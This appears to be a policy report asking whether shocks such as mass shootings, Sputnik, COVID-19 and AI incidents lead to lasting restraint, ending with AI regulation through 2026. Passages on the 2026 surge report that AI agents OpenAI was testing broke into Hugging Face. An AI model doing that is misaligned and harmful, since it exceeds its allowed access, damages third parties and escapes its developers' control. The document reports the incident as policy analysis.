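To decide whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions, the researchers paid people to read summaries without knowing the state or the year. Two readers agreed only about half the time, so the result on direction rests on 37 percent of the laws. The estimates for tightening were also too imprecise to rule out a real increase. According to a footnote, Republican and Democratic legislatures both passed significantly more laws tightening restrictions after shootings with ten or more deaths. Only 11 observations support this finding, but advocates of AI restraint could fairly point to it, since the disasters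 they fear would be much larger than a typical shooting. The study also can't detect a nationwide response, because it only compares states with each other.

Later work helps explain why more bills did not mean more restraint. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) scored 14,585 state legislators on their gun votes between 2011 and 2022, including 90 who had a mass shooting in their district. On average, these 90 voted as they had before. The data rule out a shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between legislators. Shootings at schools and shootings with nine or more deaths made no detectable difference either. If a shooting brings new bills to a vote without changing how legislators vote, the existing majority decides which of them become law.

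Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators. One Republican said party leaders had estimated that for every tweet about gun control, they would have to spend a million dollars defending the legislator's seat. The researchers could not confirm this.

The paper's method ranks legislators against others in the same state and year, so if a whole legislature moved together after a shooting, the scores probably wouldn't show it. But the paper does give a good example of how a single success can mislead. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for Newtown, Connecticut, helped pass a strict gun law after the shooting at the town's Sandy Hook Elementary School. His score moved a long way towards gun control, but shifts that large were about as common among legislators with no shooting nearby. The paper's figures also show that nearly all of his shift had happened by the 2012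 session, and the shooting was in mid-December that year.

Some evidence points the other way. *Catalyzing social change* (Berger, Jackson and Kolsarici, 2022) examined 230 mass shootings and 713 federal gun-control bills over forty years. For a given number of shootings, an increase of one standard deviation in how closely they clustered in time went with 25 percent more bills proposed in Congress and 34 percent more laws. Very few gun bills become law, so a third more is not many, and the study doesn't measure how strict they were. Still, the tanker accidents that followed the Exxon Valdez fit the same pattern, and so might a series of AI incidents within a few months.

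### Sandy Hook and the Senate

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook. President Barack Obama asked Congress to act. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, wrote an amendment to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. The National Rifle Association had rated both senators highly. In polls, around nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers.

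The Senate voted on 17 April 2013, 124 days after the shooting that killed twenty small children. Fifty-four senators supported the amendment and 46 opposed it, leaving it six short of the 60 votes it needed. A proposal to loosen gun rules got more support the same day. Fifty-seven senators voted to make states honour each other's permits to carry a concealed gun, though that proposal also failed.

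Few supporters of background checks would have voted against a senator over the issue, but many opponents of gun control would have. Opponents could also correctly say that the amendment would not have stopped the killer, who used guns his mother had bought legally. A bill can pass even if it would not have prevented the crisis that prompted it. In 1962, Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring proof that drugs work, even though thalidomide did work. But no organised group of voters was ready to punish a senator for supporting that bill.

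States changed their gun laws in both directions. New York tightened its laws in January 2013, and Colorado and Connecticut followed in the spring. Colorado voters then recalled two state senators who had supported the changes. *View the Data*, published by the gun-control advocacy group Everytown, shows that the number of gun-safety laws rose from 14 to 63 in Colorado between 1999 and 2023 and fell from 42 to 23 in Arkansas. It also shows a steep rise in new gun-safety laws across the country after Sandy Hook, which a comparison between states would miss.

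Congress eventually passed a gun law in June 2022, after shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde ten days apart. It added checks on buyers under 21 and helped pay for state programmes that take guns from people a court considers dangerous, but left out universal background checks. Poliquin, one of the researchers on state gun laws, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects advocates of gun control to be better prepared after future shootings than after past ones, so results from 1990–2014 may understate what they can now achieve.

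### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It hurt nobody and did little except transmit a radio signal. But a rocket that could lift a satellite could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile that August, but this had not alarmed Americans much. Sputnik made the danger credible, so it was a warning shot in the broad sense.

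The United States responded to Sputnik by going faster. In July 1958 Congress created NASA, and in September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars into teaching science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year. President Dwight Eisenhower thought the alarm exaggerated, partly because of spy-plane photographs that he had to keep secret. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", but after the election it emerged that the United States was ahead.

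A limit on American rockets would not have limited Soviet ones, so restraint at home had almost no supporters. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes, but the Soviet government also wanted to discuss American bases abroad, and the two countries reached no agreement at the time.

Over a longer period, Sputnik may have helped restraint a little. It led Eisenhower to bring scientists into the White House as advisers, and they helped persuade him that a ban on nuclear tests could be verified well enough to be worth negotiating. In 1967 a treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit. But by then the United States and the Soviet Union had each built hundreds of the kind of missile that had frightened people after Sputnik.

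### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. Governments imposed enormous restraints to contain the outbreak, closing schools, businesses and borders, but they have done much less to prevent the next pandemic.

In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. They missed their first deadline, in 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogens. Under the annex, they would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and medicines.

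Each half of that bargain suits different countries. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to get the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries would then be handing over data with no guarantee of vaccines in return. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators asked for up to another year in the spring of 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a calm meeting in September at which some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, negotiators were still aiming for May 2027, more than seven years after the outbreak began, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

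Even if completed, the agreement would impose little restraint. It mainly covers cooperation and supplies, and it denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

The American government paused funding for risky virus research within months of a few laboratory accidents, but took more than five years to do so again after the outbreak of COVID-19, which killed millions. Some virologists make viruses more transmissible or more deadly in order to study them, and critics fear that one will escape. In October 2014, after mishaps at federal laboratories that made nobody ill, the government stopped funding such work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and reviewed experiments case by case instead. After COVID-19, the Biden administration took until May 2024 to publish a broader review policy. A year later, just before that policy took effect, President Trump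 ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until they had one. The suspension covers only research that the federal government pays for, and no treaty limits such experiments when their purpose is peaceful.

One reason is that nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. In the United States, people's answers came to depend on their party, and China withheld evidence that might have settled the question. Biologists had also produced effective vaccines within a year, so their field looked at least as much like the solution as the problem. Many people also resented the emergency measures. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws weakening public health officials' powers, so the pandemic left some governments less able to impose restraint.

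### What decides the direction

A shock makes it politically riskier for an officeholder to do nothing, but gives her no reason to prefer one response over another. She will usually pick something she or her party already favoured. This explains why bills increased after shootings while the laws that passed suited the majority party. It also explains why the Senate deadlocked in 2013, when each side had enough votes to block the other. If so, Democratic legislatures should tighten gun laws after shootings. Luca and colleagues could not detect this, although Everytown's counts suggest that several did after 2012.

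Voters can change a legislator's calculation by threatening to vote her out, but the threat is often small. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) estimates that a mass shooting lowers the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happens. Most legislators aren't in races close enough for that to matter.

Whether a crisis leads to restraint also depends on what people think the danger is. After the elixir deaths, the danger was plainly untested drugs, and a rule against selling them reduced it. After Sputnik, the danger was that a rival had more of the technology, so a limit at home would have made things worse unless the rival accepted it too.

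Sometimes the technology that did the harm also looks like the remedy. Three weeks after the Parkland school shooting of February 2018, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle, introduced a waiting period, and let some school employees carry guns. The next year it extended this permission to teachers. Luca and colleagues quote one supporter, Representative Chuck Brannan: "It allows the good guys to stop the bad." When people see a technology as both a danger and a protection, governments may well control who can have it without limiting the total amount. The drug law of 1938 was a mild example, since sulfanilamide itself saved many lives and stayed on sale.

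### AI cyberattacks and China

People already disagree about which danger AI presents. Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that rejects both views, describes one camp that fears losing control of AI and wants to slow down, and another that fears losing a race with China and wants to speed up. The American government acted on both fears within a fortnight. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 let developers voluntarily share new models with officials for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any power to license them. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone for 18 days, until the government lifted the ban on 30 June.

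An AI cyberattack could strengthen the case for restraint or the case against it. The case for restraint is that a model that can break into hospitals is dangerous whoever built it, and that companies release such models before anyone has repaired the flaws the models can find. Building the strongest model first also doesn't keep it from China if Chinese companies can train their own systems on its answers. Anthropic and OpenAI complained to officials that Chinese companies were doing this. If American AI agents cause the damage by accident, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, limiting American companies addresses the cause directly.

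Supporters of acceleration reply that defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and no American agency can recall them. If American companies stopped developing new models, attackers would soon have newer models than the ones protecting hospitals.

Both arguments are partly right, and how much each applies depends on the type of restraint. In a hypothetical case, an American company has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A Chinese company will publish an equivalent in eight months, and defenders with access to the American model need five months to repair the worst flaws. If the American company gives defenders access immediately but delays public release for five months, they finish those repairs before attackers get either model.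 If it releases the model to everyone immediately, attackers and defenders start looking for flaws at the same time. If it had never trained the model, both would start in eight months, using the Chinese model.

On these numbers, the danger of cyberattacks supports a power to block releases and counts against a one-sided pause in training. If the repairs took a year, delaying the American release would not be enough, and an agreement with China would be worth much more. The example also assumes that the model does no harm before release, which the break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt. A company that can't control a model during testing has a reason to stop, regardless of what China does.

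The Internet Governance Project finds it incoherent to seek China's cooperation on slowing AI while denying it advanced chips. It was referring to a July 2026 letter, signed by 1,324 employees of AI companies and by Anthropic, that asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Rivals have cooperated while competing before, as when the United States raced the Soviet Union to build missiles throughout the negotiations that led to the 1963 test ban. The objection is stronger as a prediction, because a government that has spent years justifying its policy by the need to beat China will find it harder to explain why it now wants a joint limit.

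The same damage could therefore push policy in opposite directions depending on who seems to have caused it. If an American laboratory's AI agents shut down hospitals, the attack would be hard to present as a reason to build AI faster. Many people would see another Sputnik, and a reason to speed up, if Chinese military hackers used an AI model to shut down the same hospitals. In an ambiguous case, much would depend on the people with the power to block restrictions. In 2026 one of them, the president, had already promised to encourage AI.

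## Whether rules outlast the attention: AI policy after ChatGPT

A limit that legislators adopt in a hurry may be badly designed and stay in force anyway, or it may be well designed and be weakened once people stop watching. Only the second problem would contradict the last premise of the pivotal-moment argument, that restraint survives after attention has moved elsewhere. Scholars of financial regulation have argued about both problems for years. Their dispute is useful for AI because banks, like AI companies, are rich, well organised and hard for outsiders to understand. Enough time has also passed to examine the surge of attention that began with ChatGPT in November 2022.

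### Romano and Coffee on crisis laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks that Congress usually gets financial regulation wrong and then can't correct it. Her *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a recurring pattern in which legislators act only in a crisis, when they know least about what has happened, and so adopt ready-made proposals that fit the problem badly. Markets then change in ways nobody foresaw, and veto points make the law hard to revise. After accounting scandals, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made public companies pay for an expensive outside check on their internal controls. Romano complains in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies.

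One proposal is for crisis laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress passes them again. Independent experts would first judge each law against criteria written into the original statute. If the responsible committees then did nothing, the experts' recommendation would automatically go to a floor vote. By then, people would know more about both the crisis and the law.

Romano's own evidence suggests that haste is not the main problem. Technical experts negotiated the Basel accords on bank capital, usually over years and with little press coverage. She thinks the accords still worsened the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks everywhere to hold the same mortgage assets. She blames this partly on political bargaining, but mostly on an industry that changes faster than anyone can understand it. That is a good reason to review any AI law, but a weaker reason to distrust laws that follow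 a shock in particular.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, worries more about good rules disappearing. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have a little. Investors normally lose to banks for this reason. A crisis lets a political entrepreneur organise investors for a while, and reform passes. Afterwards the banks regain their advantage, so agencies write weak rules, enforcement slackens and legislators repeal parts of the law. Coffee calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve. If he is right, legislators who wait for calmer times are unlikely to pass reform at all.

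Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, takes as his main example the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He reports that regulators drafted rules on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. The Act also put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision, and Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee admits that the original figure was probably too low. But hardly any voters have a view on where such a threshold should be, so an industry can get it raised with little risk of a public fight.

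AI laws rely on similar thresholds. Several define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, often 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend ways to update such thresholds, which is sensible because the technology changes quickly. But a legislature could use the same procedure to exempt most developers without repealing the law.

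Coffee objects to expiry dates because he expects the industry to dominate the review. He adds that lawmakers and agencies usually correct overbroad rules fairly quickly anyway. Romano replies that these claims conflict, since agencies that business controls would not reliably fix bad rules. But an industry that wants less regulation would try to remove bad rules and good ones alike, so both claims could be true. She argues more convincingly that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers also lobby on financial rules in ordinary years, and that businesses often disagree with each other.

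An expiry date matters because it changes which side has to win at every veto point. Suppose a law faces four veto points, and when it comes up again each has an 80 percent chance of favouring it. If the law is permanent, opponents can repeal it only if all four turn against it, a probability of 0.2⁴, or about 0.2 percent. If it expires, supporters need all four to renew it, a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The real gap is smaller, because one election can change several veto points at once. American states also closed no major agencies in the sunset reviews that many began in the 1970s. Still, advocates of AI restraint who accept an expiry date to win votes, as supporters of the PATRIOT Act did, may be giving up a great deal.

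### Why some reforms stick

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, has studied what happens to reforms after they pass, in fields from farm subsidies to airline deregulation. In *Reforms at Risk*, he argues that the ones that last break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he says this works as some groups come to depend on the new policy, companies make investments they can't easily reverse, and opponents become weaker or more divided. Reforms are likely to struggle if their benefits are spread thinly while their costs fall early and heavily on a few. He puts little weight on polls taken when a law passes.

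Restraint on AI closely fits his description of a fragile reform, but some forms of restraint would still create defenders. A law that requires audits gives auditors a business to protect. A licensing office has staff and may build up a good record, as the FDA had by 1962. A pause creates no such business or office, and the longer it lasts, the more reason AI companies have to end it. So a pause might be harder to keep than a licensing system, even if the two were equally hard to pass.

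Good design can't guarantee that a reform will survive. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* illustrates this with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many special tax breaks. George H. W. Bush was vice president when the Act passed, so his becoming president in 1989 should have protected it, but he then pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

The risk of repeal or major change seems to be highest in the first ten years. Patashnik cites a study in which federal programmes had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially in each of those years. At 4.5 percent a year, about 37 percent would do so within the decade (1 − 0.955¹⁰). Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes another study, by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, of 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012. The likelihood of repeal rose for about ten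 years after a law was signed, then dropped sharply. Laws that one party had passed alone were more likely to be repealed than laws with the same number of votes from both parties.

The strongest evidence against Coffee's pessimism comes from referendums. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises research by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff on more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or failed in American state referendums after 1900. The two groups should have been about equally popular, so later differences between them probably come from the vote itself. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Freitas-Groff thinks this is because people stop paying attention, and he finds no sign that having a policy in place builds support for it.

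On this account, fading attention protects a law because nobody reopens the question. Coffee thinks it exposes the law to the industry it regulates. Which effect wins out for a given rule probably depends on whether anyone has a large and continuing reason to attack it, and on how much an agency must do to keep it working. Rules restraining AI look vulnerable on both counts. Freitas-Groff also found that policies persisted less where interest in them could be expected to grow after the vote, as it easily could with AI. In a smaller sample of bills in Congress, he found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

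### What the attention of 2023 produced

ChatGPT made AI prominent, but most of the public argument about limits began the following spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, called in an open letter for laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory stopped, and no government imposed one. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no particular measure, which presumably made it easier to sign.

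Britain changed course fastest. In March 2023 its government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was planning an international summit on AI safety. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the shift was a response to a perceived crisis and to the presentation of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung's approach emphasises ideas, so it may give less weight to other motives, such as Sunak's wish for Britain to lead on AI. Even so, the study is good evidence that alarm can change a government's approach within months.

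Britain's measures were much milder than the alarm. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration required nothing of its signatories. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute to test models, but gave it no power to demand access to them. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI.

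Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines the first international initiatives on generative AI: the Bletchley summit, a G7 process and reports from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. None of these was binding. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. On paper this was a conditional pause, the fourth rung, but nobody could enforce it.

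US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. Developers could carry on even if the results were bad, so this was a reporting duty, on the lowest rung. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office, which fits the slow implementation that Coffee describes.

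The European Union went further. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct, but negotiators kept the rules in the final talks that December. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

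The AI Now Institute and Leicht disagree about the value of the safety institutes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, thinks the focus on extreme risks drew attention away from harms that were already happening and tied governments more closely to the companies, which helped design the tests for their own models. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, calls the institutes the main success of the period, because they built expertise and credibility while making few enemies. Both may be describing the same fact, which is that companies have little reason to attack a body that needs their cooperation and can't stop a release.

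### The turn against regulation

Leicht was writing in December 2024, when the order was still in force but looked vulnerable. He judged that advocates had tried to pass more than the policy window allowed. Rules against future dangers impose costs immediately and offer benefits that nobody can yet see, and advocates lose credibility when their warnings don't come true. He thought the effort had also created an organised opposition, which would assemble faster next time.

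SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, had provoked much of that opposition. The AI Now Institute describes it as a set of baseline documentation and review requirements for a narrow class of models. This slightly understates its scope, since the final text also forbade developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Judged by what happens after a bad result, the bill reached the third rung. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic, which had objected to an earlier version, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company wasn't certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California warned him of the danger to the state's economy.

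In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, by the AI Now Institute's count, his company opposed SB 1047. He may have sincerely wanted federal rules and disliked state ones, which was roughly OpenAI's stated position. But until someone drafts a bill, a company can support regulation in general without giving anything up.

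Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Three weeks later, at the third summit, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation, and President Emmanuel Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity as a reason to build data centres there. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The summits' names also changed, from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris and "AI Impact" in New Delhi in 2026.

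The safety institutes survived this turn. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and competition. Leicht had worried that the American institute's link to Biden's order would endanger it. It outlasted the order, perhaps because it was part of an old standards agency and because officials who cared mainly about China also wanted someone to test models.

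In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of this moratorium, which governors and state attorneys general from both parties had opposed, along with groups concerned about children's online safety. The vote left states free to legislate, though it did not itself restrain any company. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order pursued part of what the Senate had rejected, but by a weaker route, because an executive order can't repeal a state law.

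When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting report by Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or ban the release of dangerous models.

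New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, forbade the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law lacks that prohibition and resembles SB 53. Both states ended up with a weaker version of a stricter bill, as Freitas-Groff's findings on Congress would suggest. Leicht was right that the opponents would be organised the next time, but they weakened the legislation without preventing it.

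### The European delay

Coffee argued in 2018 that Europe was better protected against this kind of retreat. Congress can change direction when one party wins it, but no single party or election controls the European Union. Lobbyists who persuade the German or French government still have most of their lobbying left to do. He concluded that Europe was slower both to reform and to undo its reforms.

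The AI Act is a partial counterexample. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start applying in August 2026. Six days before they did, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late, but the Commission had also begun to see regulation as a threat to Europe's competitiveness. In February 2025 it had abandoned a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. That spring, a little over a year before the Omnibus changed the Act's text, the AI Now Institute noted that officials wanted to soften the rules in practice without changing the text, partly to avoid appearing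 to give in to American pressure.

The timetable for the general-purpose model rules did not change. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. One likely reason is that the high-risk duties would have fallen on thousands of European companies, while those for the largest models fall mostly on a few American ones. Coffee's theory predicts the opposite outcome if one considers only how well organised the opponents are. The outcome makes more sense if legislators listen mainly to companies in their own countries.

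### What survived, and in what form

The table lists the main measures that resulted from the surge, and two parts of the AI Act that the Commission had proposed earlier. "Below 1" means the measure placed no legal duty on developers.

| Measure | Rung | Legal form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 4, as a request | Open letter | No major laboratory complied |
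| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Below 1 | Open letter | Asked for no specific measure |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, September 2023 | 4, conditional | Company policy | Removed in February 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 1 | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Below 1 | Political declaration | Later summits turned to other aims |
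| British and American safety institutes, November 2023 | Below 1 | Government bodies without their own statute | Both operating under new names |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 4, conditional | Voluntary promise | Nobody can enforce them |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | 1 and 2, with a power to withdraw models (3) | Statute | In force |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, 2024 | 2, with limits on sale (3) | Statute | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
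| EU bans on certain uses of AI, 2024 | 5, for those uses | Statute | In force since February 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 3 | Bill | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 1 | Statute | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 1 | Statute | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Statutes have lasted best. None has been repealed, though the European Union postponed an important part of the AI Act. Both safety institutes still exist, but their missions have changed. The executive order ended as soon as the other party took over the presidency.

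The most demanding voluntary promise also failed. In September 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, about 29 months later. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise would therefore no longer apply when competitors are close behind, which is when it matters most. The change can be defended, since a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, so this precedent should worry its supporters.

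The ranking of legal forms deserves only modest confidence, because there are few cases and the forms differ in what they required. The surviving statutes in the United States require little and are also young. By December 2026 the general-purpose model rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act had existed for a combined total of about 4.6 years since enactment, and each still had most of the dangerous first decade ahead of it. If each had the 4.5 percent yearly risk that Patashnik cites for federal programmes, there would be an 81 percent chance that all three would still be intact (0.955⁴·⁶). Their survival is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI laws are more or less durable than ordinary ones.

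### Did anything on the top three rungs pass?

No legislature in the United States enacted a ban, a pause or a power to block the release of frontier models between November 2022 and the end of 2025. The European Union did enact measures of these kinds, but most of them did not originate in the surge of attention. The AI Act bans a few uses, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour, and bars the sale of high-risk systems that don't meet its requirements. The European Commission had proposed both measures in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

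The Commission's power to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market is the best candidate for a restraint produced by the surge in attention. Developers don't need permission before release, as they would under a licence, and the Commission would probably use the power only after something had gone wrong. It could not do so until August 2026, so there is little evidence about whether officials would risk a trade dispute by withdrawing a popular American model once the public had lost interest.

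The ChatGPT surge is therefore a poor test of whether restraint lasts, because so little restraint passed. It is stronger evidence against the third premise, that officeholders adopt restraint and not a milder rule. But restraint came closer to becoming law in California and New York than the final laws suggest. In both states, both chambers voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the provision failed only when it reached the governor. Capoccia and Kelemen would count these as near misses.

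## The surge of 2026: what became possible and what did not

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed no law restraining frontier AI, despite alarming incidents that year, calls for regulation from AI companies themselves, and an election in which many voters cared about data centres. The federal limits closest to becoming law were on chip sales to China. Voters had approved dozens of limits on data centres.

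### From Claude Mythos to the midterms

In April, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their best hacking models from the general public. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) describes how quickly this changed the mood at the White House, which had opposed AI rules for more than a year. Officials began to discuss reviewing models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said an FDA-like process might be necessary.

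By June the proposal for government review of frontier models had weakened. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would reportedly have made review compulsory, and a draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days and lets developers refuse. Frazier had argued that the president could not legally require vetting unless Congress created that power, which may explain part of the change. But officials could already restrain a particular product, as the Commerce Department did on 12 June with its order on two Anthropic models.

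Officials can misuse this discretion to block a model because its maker is out of favour, unless a statute defines what counts as dangerous and a court can review the decision. Shortly before Mythos appeared, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials could use the June order against companies in conflict with the administration.

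In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Legislators responded within weeks. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill whose sponsors cited the attack. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July. He wanted a committee to vote on the bill in September, but by mid-September it had not yet had a hearing. *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from Anthropic and employees of AI companies on deliberately slowing AI development, also appeared in July.

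On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed the same day. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation. But *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) found senators of both parties doubtful that Congress would act. Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and apparently did not count the break-in at Hugging Face as one.

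Two agreements followed before the end of the month. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Then Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. AP describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open later regulation.

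On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, Tech Policy Press, 2026) lists at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

### What passed, what is pending and what is voluntary

The table sorts the year's main results by rung and legal form. "Below 1" again means a measure places no legal duty on developers.

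| Measure | Rung | Legal form | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | |
| Limits on two Anthropic models, June | 3 | Agency order | Lifted after 18 days |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 or 2 | State statute | Enacted |
| Data-centre ballot measures, November | Varies; limits on building | Vote of the public | More than 40 passed |
| Licences for Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres | 3, for access to chips | Agency rule | In force since 19 November |
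| **Pending** | | | |
| Chip-export provisions | 3 to 5, for sales to China | Part of the defence bill | Leaders agreed; no final vote |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 and 2, with an emergency power (3) | House bill | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 3 | House bill | No floor vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3, 4 and 5 | Bill in both chambers | No floor vote |
| **Voluntary** | | | |
| Early government access to models, June | Below 1 | Executive order | Developers may decline |
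| Companies' own pauses | 4, while they last | Company decision | Each company decides when to resume |
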